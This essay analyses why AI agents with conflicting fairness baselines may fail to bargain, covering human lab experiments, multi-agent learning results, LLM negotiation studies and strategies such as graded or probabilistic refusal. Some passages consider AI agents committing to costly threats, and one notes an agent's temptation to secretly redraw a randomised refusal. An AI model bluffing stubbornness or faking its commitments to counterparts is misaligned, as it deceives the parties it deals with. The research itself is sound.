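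Then the pair rolled dice, with a 1 in 12 chance that the firm would pay the claims in full. Otherwise the budget shrank to 2,050 points, and the two had 15 minutes to agree on how to share it. If they failed, neither got any points. The claims were 81% and 40% of the smaller budget, a total of 121%, which is close to the 120% of the cluster that A's and B's baselines add up to.

The quiz winner and loser had equal bargaining power, because they had the same rights in the talks and both got nothing if the talks failed. In earlier experiments without claims, people in such symmetrical positions had almost always split the money equally. In this experiment, the old claims influenced the talks from the opening offers to the final deals.

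Before the talks, Gächter and Riedl privately asked each participant what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The deals closely followed these judgments. Pairs whose judgments conflicted took longer to agree and often settled only at the last minute. Because participants answered beforehand, they could not have invented these views afterwards to excuse how the talks had gone. But the experimenters did not assign the judgments, so people with conflicting views might also have differed in other ways that slowed them down.

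One result goes against the argument about A and B. Participants with the smaller claim felt strongly obliged to accept less than half. The rules allowed them to insist on an equal split, as B does, but many thought that the winner deserved more. The old claims exceeded the budget by 21%, but the shares that participants themselves considered fair exceeded it by less, because the losers partly accepted the winners' claims.

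### Pretending to be stubborn

A bargainer who refuses to change their demand may be sincere or may be imitating someone who is. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) studied this imitation in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, using 2,180 games played by 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. In each game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrank by 10% after each round.

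In some versions of the game, each student had a 25% chance of facing a robot that demanded 70% and never accepted less. The students knew this but could not tell whether a particular opponent was a robot. In some versions, either player could also walk away, which gave each player a third of the money still available. Economists call this an outside option.

When the game included robots and players couldn't walk away, 45% of the students opened by demanding exactly 70%, as the robots did. When players could walk away, only 13% did. A demand for 70% leaves the other player 30%, which is less than the third they can get by leaving. The other player therefore has no reason to give in to a robot, so a student gains nothing by posing as one.

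Without robots, the outside option made little difference to how often students made aggressive demands. About 11% opened by demanding more than two thirds when they could not walk away, and about 10% did so when they could. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that the robots had given everyone the same idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, and that without this shared belief players had no particular kind of stubborn person to imitate.

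Heggedal and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so this remains an interpretation. They tested one alternative explanation, that students were using the robots to hide their greed. In another version of the experiment, players learned after each game whether they had faced a robot or a person. The share of demands for 70% changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that embarrassment had not held players back when there were no robots.

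According to the abstract, outside options ensure timely agreements only if players share a belief about what counts as obstinate. The results support this for imitation but not for delay. The option to walk away cut the average delay from 1.6 rounds to 0.3 with robots, and it still cut it by about 0.6 rounds without them.

Agreeing sooner saved the players money, but they were no better off overall because many of them walked away from offers worth more than a third of the total. Without robots, the demands that made the other player walk out immediately averaged 61%. An opponent who took the outside option instead of accepting such a demand got 33% of the money rather than 39%.

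These walkouts are the clearest evidence in these experiments that bargainers will refuse a deal even when refusing leaves them worse off. The bargainers lost little by walking out, though, whereas A gives up 30 of the 50 units on offer when it refuses B's demand. The blockade would also be a poor deterrent to bluffing. A self-interested B would give in to a truly stubborn A to avoid it, so A could gain by pretending to be stubborn.

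### From people to AI agents

The students in all these experiments could abandon their principles at the last moment, and many did. The only players that could not back down were computer programs, namely the robots in Oslo and Copenhagen and those of Roth and Schoumaker's training programs that always repeated their demands. The experimenters never paired two of these programs with each other. Two robots that each demanded 70% would never have agreed, and A and B are in the same position.

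There is little evidence on this combination because economists have mostly studied appeals to a principle separately from the power to commit (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016). The lottery games therefore show how people argue for equal money, but not what would happen if they had committed to it beforehand.

The stakes were also small. Students in Gächter and Riedl's experiment earned about €12.50 on average, and the largest prize in the lottery games described here was $40. Someone who would give up a few euros to reject an unequal offer might not give up 60% of a firm's computing to do the same. But a large loss could also make people angrier and less willing to yield, so higher stakes could raise or lower the failure rate.

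None of these researchers report asking people whether they felt extorted. A student who walked out might have disliked getting the smaller share, wanted to punish the other player, or refused on principle to reward pressure. All three motives lead to the same choice, and Heggedal and colleagues think the first two may both have played a part. In the lottery games and in Vienna, the experimenters set the penalty for failing to agree, so neither player had chosen it to threaten the other. To test the extortion premise, an experimenter could let one player decide whether to attach a costly threat to a demand, then compare refusals with those of players who faced the same payoffs but whom no one had threatened.

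The findings about information and training seem the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because they require only that bargainers form expectations from experience and act on them. An agent that has usually been given 70% has reason to expect it again, whether or not it has feelings about fairness. Roth and Murnighan's results suggest that such agents should be most likely to fail to agree when neither can tell what the other knows, a difficulty that doesn't depend on human psychology either.

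The implications of the chip result for AI agents are less clear. People ignored chips as a standard because chips meant nothing to them, even though the standard was strategically as good as money. An agent trained on human writing may have learned the same sense of which arguments deserve attention. But agents trained only against one another could come to take seriously a principle that people would find as arbitrary as a count of chips.

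The lawsuit experiments depend most on human self-serving bias. An AI agent may not read evidence in this one-sided way. If it does, a developer could copy the 1995 experiment by having the agent assess the dispute before telling it which side it represents. But the people at the firm that writes the agent's instructions may sincerely conclude that the firm's history supports the baseline that suits them, and the agent would then follow that baseline without being biased itself.

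Bargaining for someone else does little to protect people from self-serving judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students randomly assigned to represent one side of an injury case, note that earlier research had found such judgments in lawyers and law students who take on a client's role.

The students in Vienna who lost the quiz accepted less partly because they recognised the winners' claims, which helped the two sides agree. AI agents might also lack this recognition. If B's designers give it an equal split as its baseline and no reason to respect A's history, B will not accept less on account of that history, and the gap between the two agents will be the full 20 units.

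## Experiments on AI agents that bargain

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained simple game-playing agents separately, gave some of them different notions of fairness, and then had them play each other. This is close to a test that Roth and Schoumaker never ran, which would pair people trained to expect one division with people trained to expect another. Such pairings are easy to arrange with software. More recent experiments use language models and mostly measure how generous the models are and how often they make a deal.

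### Agents trained apart

The simplest game in the 2021 work is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Over many rounds, two players each choose a concert without seeing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, neither gets anything.

Reasonable notions of fairness pick different outcomes in this game. A utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff, so it picks Bach, which yields 5 points. An egalitarian rule maximises the smaller payoff, so it picks Stravinsky. Nash's rule maximises the product of the players' gains, so it has them alternate between the concerts. Alternating gives average gains of 3 and 1.5 points, for a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives a product of 4.

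One kind of agent plays a form of tit-for-tat. It learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the score of the fairness notion its designer chose, and a punishment policy. It cooperates until it detects that the other player is defecting, then punishes. Some of these agents use the utilitarian rule. Others subtract a penalty for inequality from the total payoff, which leads them to choose Stravinsky.

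The researchers compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, report these average points per round:

| Pair of agents | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
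| Both averse to inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both averse to inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each, trained separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the agents separately barely lowered their payoffs when they shared a fairness notion. When their notions differed, their payoffs fell to zero, whichever player held which notion. The zeros are due in large part to the design. Players who choose different concerts in this game get nothing, and these agents could not change their notion, so they kept choosing different concerts.

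A second kind of agent started with no notion of fairness and learned by a method called LOLA, in which each learner takes account of how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Different LOLA runs settled on different conventions, which were always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. Agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points with the partner they had trained with, but 1.30 and 0.70 with a stranger. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, LOLA agents cooperated with strangers too.

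The LOLA result is the better evidence that separately built agents may have incompatible baselines, because the incompatibility arose without anyone designing it. Two firms could use the same training method, give no instructions about fairness, and still end up with agents that expect different divisions.

### When another norm looks like cheating

In a second game, unlike in the concert game, the agents treated each other's choices as defection. This game is closer to the quarrel between A and B. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the first coin only by stepping onto it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Only the agent whose colour matches the second coin can take the second.

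The agents' total payoff is highest if they always take the joint coin. A rule that also values equality lets the agent that gains less from the joint coin occasionally take a coin of its own without being punished. Stastny and colleagues found that their agents sometimes classified such moves as defection and punished them, even though the other agent was following an impartial rule. The punishment hurt both agents, although each was cooperating by its own standard.

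Each pair of agents received a score from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under whichever fairness notion rated it more highly. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the notions assigned one way and 0.92 with the assignment reversed.

The cluster example suggests a likely reason for this gap. If A believes in last year's shares and B in an equal split, they claim 70 and 50 units, which is 20 too many. If they swap beliefs, A claims only 50 and B only 30, and 20 units are left over. They disagree about the same principles in both cases, but the disagreement does harm only when each agent holds the principle that favours it. Similarly, trouble arises in the coin game if the agent that gains less thinks it may take extra coins and its partner disagrees. If their views are reversed,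 the agent that gains less never takes the extra coins its partner would have allowed.

The harmful arrangement may arise more often than it would by chance, because firms choose their agents' principles, and the lawsuit experiments suggest that people sincerely favour the principle that suits their own side.

### Norm-adaptive policies

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different fairness notions in different circumstances. Their version changes the tit-for-tat agent as follows:

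1. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable fairness notions instead of one. The agent starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If the agent detects that its partner is only following a different notion, it draws again from its own set.
3. If it detects real defection, it punishes, as before.

The agent punishes others only after ruling out an honest disagreement. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their two sets had no notion in common. In the coin game, the score of the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when one of the two agents became flexible, and to 0.91 when the other did instead.

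If A were built this way, it would check whether B's demand for 50 units follows from a principle that A recognises before calling the demand extortion. A would need an equal split on its list of principles, and B would need last year's shares on its own list to recognise A's demand in the same way. Unlike A and B, who might lack this information, the agents in these experiments knew exactly what every outcome was worth to each other, which makes it much easier to infer what rule a partner is following.

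### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent tends to end up following its partner's preferred rule. The working draft shows this with a simple procedure in which each agent announces which notions it accepts. If the two lists overlap, the agents choose at random from the overlap, and otherwise each falls back on a default. In the concert game, the first player does better under the utilitarian rule and the second under the inequality-averse one. The payoffs, with the first player's written first, are:

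| | Second accepts only its preferred rule | Second accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts only its preferred rule | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| First accepts both rules | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

This is Chicken again. If both players are flexible, either can gain by becoming rigid, but if both do, both get nothing. If the first player thinks the second is rigid with probability *p*, it can expect 4 − 4*p* points from rigidity and 3 − *p* from flexibility, so rigidity is better only if *p* is below 1/3. The threshold for the second player is also 1/3.

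When two players are indifferent between the concerts and only want to meet, being willing to accept either one never makes a player worse off. So the disadvantage of being flexible comes from the conflict over which deal to make, and better communication would not remove it.

The published paper gives a more general argument, which applies to any pair of agents that insist on rules they prefer. Suppose the first player insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky. If the first player got more than 2 points by insisting against such an opponent, it would have no reason to accept Stravinsky, and the second player's insistence would be useless. By the same reasoning, the second player must get no more than 1 point from the clash. So if neither agent is to be exploitable, neither can do better in a clash than by giving way.

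In the cluster, that limits A to 50 units and B to 30, so a clash between two unexploitable agents wastes at least 20 units, compared with 60 in the blockade. Flexible agents can avoid wasting even those 20 units, but only by giving rigid opponents a reason to stay rigid.

### How often language models agree

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts with private information and agreed 98.9% of the time, against 100% for a benchmark of ideally rational bargainers. They took about three rounds to agree, while the benchmark took 1.25. After accounting for value lost to delay, they realised 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for the benchmark. Private information, one of the rival explanations for bargaining failure, seems mostly to have delayed these agents' deals.

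AI agents can agree often and still reach poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a Pareto-efficient deal only 14.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 21.2%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both efficient and fair.

Models agree so readily partly because they concede a lot. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, programs that estimate what the other players want and update the estimate after each acceptance or refusal. Players in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They knew only their own values and could each make three proposals.

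In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain, GPT-4o 62%, Gemini 42% and the Bayesian agents 80%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents gained the most even though they asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

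This game is a poor guide to the cluster. A player who refused a trade kept all their chips and could expect further offers, so they risked little by bargaining hard, whereas A and B lose most of a year's computing in a blockade. Qian and colleagues also never had different types of player bargain with each other, so nobody knows how the generous models would have fared against the greedy Bayesian agents. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from May 2024, and their developers have long since replaced them.

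### What language models refuse

The ultimatum game tests refusal more directly, because refusing an offer leaves both sides with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what they would offer and, separately, what they would accept. The models were GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 3 models, a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral 7B. All but GPT-5 mini ran on an ordinary laptop, and none is close to the strongest systems of 2026. For two AI models dividing $10, the estimates are:

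| Model | Average offer to the other side | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | Under 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reduced to 32B | 54% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 2% |

The models never played each other, but the averages suggest which pairs would have reached a deal. Every model offers more than it would accept, so each would make a deal with a copy of itself. However, GPT-5 mini's average offer of 9% is below the stated minimum of four of the other five models, so those four would probably reject it. This resembles what Stastny and colleagues found, since a test that pairs each model only with itself would miss these failures.

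The answers also depended on whom the model was bargaining for. Llama 3.3 70B gave away 92% when it played for itself but recommended offering about 7% when it advised a person facing an AI. A and B bargain for firms, so a model's generosity when playing for itself is weak evidence of how it would behave in their place.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on a fixed series of offers and varied what they would get by refusing. Only one model set its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept, at the level that payoff justified. Another accepted every offer in all 540 games, even taking 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40. Two refused almost every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more than refusing. The paper concludes that a threshold is evidence of a preference only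 if it changes with the payoff for refusing, and that a model whose threshold stays at the usual human value has probably memorised it.

That test is sensible for a self-interested agent, but an agent with a strict policy against extortion would fail it. Agent A refuses 50 units whether the blockade would leave it with 20 or with 5, because its threshold comes from its baseline and not from the disagreement point, which is the payoff from refusing. To tell whether an agent is applying a principle or repeating a memorised number, an experimenter would have to change the baseline and see whether the threshold changes with it.

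### Where a language model's baseline might come from

An equal split is an obvious candidate for a default. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. The rate was 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini. Nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal result. The agents had different projects and could both have gained from unequal shares, but they split the resource equally without finding out what the other needed. The models therefore do sometimes default to an equal split, but far too rarely to ensure that two of them will both start from one.

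*Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that the fairness criterion a model applies depends on what the question asks it to decide, not on the allocation itself. Models applied different criteria when asked whether a share was acceptable than when asked whether to trade one bundle for another. If A's firm asks its agent whether an offer is acceptable and B's firm asks its agent whether to swap, two copies of one model could judge the same division differently, even though neither firm mentioned fairness.

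People's own views can also affect how their agents bargain. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated in person.

A firm that mentions last year's shares may also influence its agent without giving it a baseline. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements, while what the agents valued had much less effect. An agent told that last year's share was 70 units might open at 70 only because it had seen the number, and then concede without treating a smaller share as unfair. The number would then be an anchor for haggling and would not lead to a blockade.

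Models can also refuse an equal split. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a case in which one agent proposed five tokens each and claimed the more important role for itself. The other agent refused, citing the disrespectful tone and the assumption that its own role mattered less. This is a single case, and the reasons a model gives for a choice may not be what caused it. But the refusal suggests that an equal split does not always satisfy an agent that wants equality.

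### When instructions differ

Bargaining often fails when experimenters give agents less accommodating goals. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model driving agents with various objectives failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials, or 31%. They generally agreed more often in fairness-oriented settings than when both agents were aggressive. They also agreed more often when traffic density was unequal, perhaps because the imbalance gave both agents the same reason for one of them to yield.

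This result shows that instructions can make an easy-going model bargain aggressively. But A and B seek only what they believe is theirs, whereas the aggressive agents seek more and might accept a poor deal once they see that holding out has failed.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) has the experimental design closest to A and B's situation. It gives agents opposing ethical frameworks, drawn from philosophical texts, and asks them to allocate resources when no allocation can satisfy every framework. It studies how fairness develops as the agents deliberate, whereas A and B's problem begins when deliberation has failed and each can still threaten the other.

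### An experiment that varies the baseline

None of these experiments gives two language models different entitlements to the same resource, tells them to refuse extortion, and lets refusal destroy most of the value. A model's readiness to concede a few chips or imaginary dollars is weak evidence about what it would do under that instruction. The cluster could serve as the test, with each agent's instructions stating one of two principles. The units claimed would then be:

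| | B believes in last year's shares (30) | B believes in an equal split (50) |
|---|---|---|
| A believes in last year's shares (70) | 100 | 120 |
| A believes in an equal split (50) | 80 | 100 |

The most useful comparison is between the pair that claims 120 units and the pair that claims 80. The agents in both pairs disagree about principles, but only the first pair has incompatible baselines. Half the agents in every cell would also be told never to give in to extortion, and the other half would be told to get as many units as they can. Everything else would stay the same, including the 20 units apiece in a blockade.

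Both agents would see all the payoffs and each other's principles and commitments, which would rule out private information and bad timing as causes of failure. Before answering a demand, each agent would say whether it considered the demand extortion. To measure how much of the effect was anchoring, the experimenter would show another group the number 70 somewhere irrelevant, such as in last year's electricity bill. In a separate group, the cluster's software would impose the blockade automatically whenever talks failed, so that neither agent was threatening the other. The experimenter would run every version both with two copies of one model and with models from different developers.

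If the argument about A and B is right, blockades should be common among agents that claim 120 units and refuse extortion, and rare in all other groups. Each agent in that group should also call the other's demand extortion. If these agents settle at 60/40 anyway, then current models do not refuse extortion strictly enough for the argument to apply to them. If blockades are just as common among the agents that claim only 80 units, then the instruction to refuse extortion is making the models less willing to compromise in general, and their baselines have little effect.

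## Accepting some unfair bargains without rewarding extortion

An agent that uses graded refusal accepts some bargains it thinks unfair, but only on terms that leave the other side no better off than a fair bargain would. This is a middle course between always giving way to sincere opponents and never giving way. Always giving way encourages firms to build more such opponents, while two agents that never give way end up in the blockade.

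### Making unfairness cost both sides

Yudkowsky proposed the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players can read each other's code, so they can make binding agreements.

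If both players cooperate in all four rounds, they get (12, 12), which the first player considers fair. Without a deal, they get (8, 8). Suppose the second player will cooperate in only three rounds and wants the first to cooperate in all four, which would give (9, 14). The first player would gain a point by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it only that bargain.

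But the second player might be honest and simply have a different idea of fairness. Suppose it thinks (11, 13) is right and sees (12, 12) as an unfair demand. If the first player accepts (11, 13), it rewards the second for holding that view, and other players then have a reason to adopt similar views. Yudkowsky's new suggestion was that the first player could safely accept something like (10, 11):

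| Outcome | Second player's result compared with its 12 points at (12, 12) | Should the first player accept? |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 14) | 2 more | No |
| (11, 13) | 1 more | No |
| (10, 11) | 1 less | Yes |

The second player can accept (10, 11) for the same reason. The first player got only 10 points, when by the second player's standard it should have had 11, so it gained nothing by insisting on (12, 12). Both players get less than they wanted but more than they would with no deal.

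To find such a compromise, each player prepares a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for the player and at least slightly worse for the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, the list is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The players settle where their lists meet, but if a player's list becomes too lopsided before that, the player stops and accepts no deal.

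Suppose that in the cluster, for every 10 units A gives up on its list, B loses one. A's list is (70, 30), (60, 29), (50, 28) and so on. B does the same from an equal split, so its list is (50, 50), (49, 40), (48, 30) and so on. If the points between these steps are filled in, the lists meet where A gets about 47.8 units and B about 27.8. The agents waste about 24 units instead of the 60 they would lose in the blockade.

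Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues formalized the idea in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have some response that keeps the outcome inside its set, and its acceptable responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with what the others do. Garrabrant proved that the players' sets then always overlap. The players choose an outcome in the overlap for which no other outcome there would be better for one player without being worse for another.

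The proof does not guarantee that the overlap contains a good outcome. If A and B each impose a penalty of a third of a unit for every unit they give up, their lists meet at (40, 20), where B does no better than in the blockade. Any larger penalty leaves B worse off than with no deal.

The penalty must also account for everything the other side can get elsewhere. Suppose a seller thinks £100 is a fair price for 100 paperclips. The buyer thinks this is too much, so the seller offers 50 clips for £40. The buyer gains less from that sale than from the fair one. But if another seller makes the same offer, the buyer can get 100 clips for £80, and both sellers have rewarded the buyer for refusing to pay the fair price.

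### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

Armstrong responded to Yudkowsky's post with a simpler rule that wastes less. Each player gets the share the other considers fair for it. In the cluster, B thinks A deserves 50 units and A thinks B deserves 30, so the outcome is (50, 30) and 20 units stay idle.

These are also the shares each agent would get by surrendering, so the rule gives both the most that two unexploitable agents can get from a clash. An agent loses nothing by holding to its principle and gains nothing if the other surrenders.

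But the rule gives the agents no reason to be generous. A's share depends only on what B thinks A deserves. If A announced that B deserved only 25 units, B's share would drop to 25 and A would still get 50. One commenter on the post imagined "pirates", players who maximise their own payoff and, when two options are equally good for them, choose the one that hurts the other player more. Armstrong's rule leaves everyone exposed to pirates. With the one-in-ten penalty, the same announcement would reduce A's share by about half a unit, which is enough to deter a pirate.

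A player that can hurt another without losing anything itself can also threaten to do so. For example, A could threaten to lower its opinion of B's fair share to 25 unless B raises its opinion of A's fair share to 55. Armstrong acknowledged that players could blackmail each other while negotiating such changes. The same negotiation could also help both agents, since each would gain 10 units if both came to regard 60/40 as fair.

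A very small penalty keeps most of the advantage of Armstrong's rule. If each agent imposes a penalty of one unit per hundred, A gets 49.8 units and B gets 29.8. But an agent that misreads the other's list, or slightly enjoys the other's losses, might ignore a penalty worth a fifth of a unit. Agents that trust each other less therefore need larger penalties, which waste more.

### Refusing some of the time

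The responder to a take-it-or-leave-it offer can only say yes or no, so it can't leave units idle. It can still make greed unprofitable by refusing some of the time. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested this for Yudkowsky's example. If the first player accepts (11, 13) with a probability of 80%, the second can expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as it would get at (12, 12).

Mikhail Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that this leaves the second player indifferent between the fair bargain and the unfair one. The first player should therefore accept slightly less often. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia page that presents Yudkowsky's version, gives a formula for dividing $10 when the responder thinks $5 each is fair. The responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability

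(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. On average, the proposer gets $4.98, slightly less than it would get from an equal split, and the responder gets $3.32. A responder that always refused the offer would get nothing.

In the cluster a refusal leaves each agent with 20 units, so the formula needs to change. Suppose A demands *x* units, B thinks A deserves *f*, and A would get *d* in the blockade. If B accepts with probability *p*, A can expect *px* + (1 − *p*)*d* units. This is less than *f* as long as

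*p* < (*f* − *d*) / (*x* − *d*)

For A's demand of 70, the limit is (50 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 0.6. For B's demand of 50, which A judges against a fair share of 30, the limit is (30 − 20) / (50 − 20), or one third. The results, before the small reduction that makes the unfair demand a losing one, are:

| | Probability of acceptance | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 70 and B responds | 0.6 | 50 | 26 |
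| B demands 50 and A responds | 1/3 | 30 | 30 |

By following this rule, B gets on average only 4 units less than it would by accepting A's demand. The rule benefits B overall if it leads more than one in six partners to offer 50 units instead of 30. Strict refusal would have to persuade more than one in three. Graded refusal leaves A with 20 units less than the 50 it could have accepted, so the rule benefits A only if it persuades more than half of A's partners to offer 70.

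These figures assume that the agent making the demand doesn't try to avoid rewarding the other's stubbornness. If A knows B's rule and cares only about how many units it gets, it can do no better than propose an equal split, which gives B everything it asked for. Arbital suggests that a proposer can randomise too. If a responder accepts only $9 out of $10, the proposer might offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then expects $4.50 and would have done better to ask for $5.

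If A applies this idea in the cluster, it proposes an equal split one time in six and demands 70 units the rest of the time. A then expects 50 units and B expects 30, as under Armstrong's rule. If B makes the proposals, it can offer 70/30 half the time and 50/50 half the time, with the same averages. In both cases the agents end up at 70/30 with probability 1/2, at 50/50 with probability 1/6, and in the blockade with probability 1/3.

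A firm might still prefer to leave 20 units idle. The average loss is the same, but the lottery carries a one-in-three chance of losing 60 units, which could matter a great deal to a firm that bargains once a year.

Samin also applies the rule to Chicken. In his version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 points, a driver loses 100 points in a crash, and the fair result is 2 points each. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve about 97% of the time and the first will still average less than 2 points. A small risk of breakdown is enough to deter an unfair demand when breakdown would be terrible for the side making it.

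The formula does not include the responder's losses. If a blockade would bankrupt B's firm but cost A's firm no more than before, B would still have to refuse four times in ten. The rule removes A's reason to make the demand, but it does not limit B's losses if A makes it anyway.

### When a refusal isn't final

The arithmetic also holds only if a refusal ends the talks. Suppose A demands 70 units and, if B refuses, offers an equal split. A can then expect 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 units, well above the 50 it would get by offering an equal split at the start. B would find it hard to refuse the second offer, because the alternative is a blockade.

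A reader raised this problem in the discussion of Samin's post. Samin replied that the responder should always reject early offers, explain its rule, and randomise only over the offer that is really the last. The reader was not satisfied. A proposer may raise its offer because it tried its alternative and found it worse than expected, or because it learned something about the goods, and a responder that ignores all second offers will miss good deals. The responder often can't tell new information from a tactic. Two AI agents could make a final offer credible by committing to it, but then the method depends on the same ability to commit that made the blockade likely.

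The other side must also believe that the agent will abide by the lottery's result. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss before an annual review how likely they were to stay under each possible rating. The probabilities ran from 100% for the top rating to 50% for a formal performance warning. The employee received an average rating, which meant a 90% chance of staying, then rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll, though the employee had offered to fix a random seed in advance. An agent that has drawn "refuse" and faces a loss of 10 or 30 units has a strong reason to draw again, so the other side needs some way to check the draw.

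### Softer targets and skewed claims

If everyone uses graded refusal, an agent gains nothing by inflating what it considers its fair share. But some agents will always accept, and a proposer that can't tell which ones may do well by making high demands of everyone. Suppose B accepts a demand for 70 units 59% of the time, so A can expect 49.5 units from making it. If one partner in 40 always accepts and the rest respond like B, A can expect slightly more than 50 units from demanding 70 of everyone.

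B can compensate by refusing more often. If one partner in ten always accepts, B and the others need to lower their acceptance rate to about 55%. If more than 60% of partners always accept, the demand stays profitable even if the rest always refuse. Arbital makes a similar point about the ultimatum game and suggests it as a reason people refuse low offers so often.

Arbital also gives figures from one experiment in which people divided $10. Responders accepted offers of $4 about 79% of the time and offers of $3 about 45% of the time. The proposer's expected gain was $4.80 from an equal offer, $4.74 from offering $4, and only $3.15 from offering $3. Responders therefore refused $3 offers much more often than deterrence required. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were too lenient with small unfairness. They accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer could expect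 $5.52 from offering them that amount.

These responses resemble graded refusal but don't show that people are following it. A dislike of unequal shares would also make someone refuse a $3 offer more often than a $4 one. Arbital cites one result against this simple explanation: people accept $2 much more readily when they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

Firms might have their agents revise their idea of fairness after many refusals. In the discussion of Samin's post, a reader doubted that an agent could do this without becoming exploitable again. If B lowers its idea of a fair share whenever blockades become common, A has a reason to cause blockades. Yet if neither agent ever revises its view, the two firms will keep losing an average of 20 units a year.

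### Opting out

DiGiovanni raises a different objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A side that expects the other to back down may prefer not to take part in Yudkowsky's procedure. He accepts that if both sides agree to the procedure, they avoid conflict without rewarding greedy claims.

In the cluster, A can expect 50 units under Armstrong's rule. If A instead commits to 70 and B gives way with probability *r*, A can expect 20 + 50*r* units. A does better by opting out if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to give way. B can expect 30 units under the rule, so its threshold is one third, the same as when it could get 30 by looking at A's program first.

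Those limits equal the acceptance probabilities in the lottery, which suggests that B could use graded refusal against everyone, including agents that opt out. B would then accept A's demand for 70 slightly less than 60% of the time, and A would gain nothing by opting out. But A must know this before it commits itself, because an agent that locked in its demand before learning whom it would face can no longer respond.

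DiGiovanni adds that the procedure itself may change what an agent asks for. In his example, a well-meaning AI called Friendly faces one called Clippy, which doesn't share its values. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that Friendly will back down. It also expects that if it joins the procedure, Friendly will no longer fear a damaging conflict and will demand more, so it stays out.

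The same could happen between A and B. Suppose B would claim 50 units if it feared a blockade, but 60 once it knew that A had joined the procedure. A would then get only 40 units by joining, so it would be better off opting out if it thought B was more than 40% likely to give way.

To fix this, DiGiovanni proposes that Friendly commit to asking for no more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy stays out. This commitment is hard to prove, because Friendly can show Clippy its current claim, but Clippy also needs to know what Friendly would have claimed if Clippy had stayed out. If Friendly is a fixed program, Clippy might run a copy of it and tell the copy that Clippy has opted out. That test is less informative if Friendly keeps gathering information before it decides, or if it draws conclusions about Clippy from the opt-out itself.

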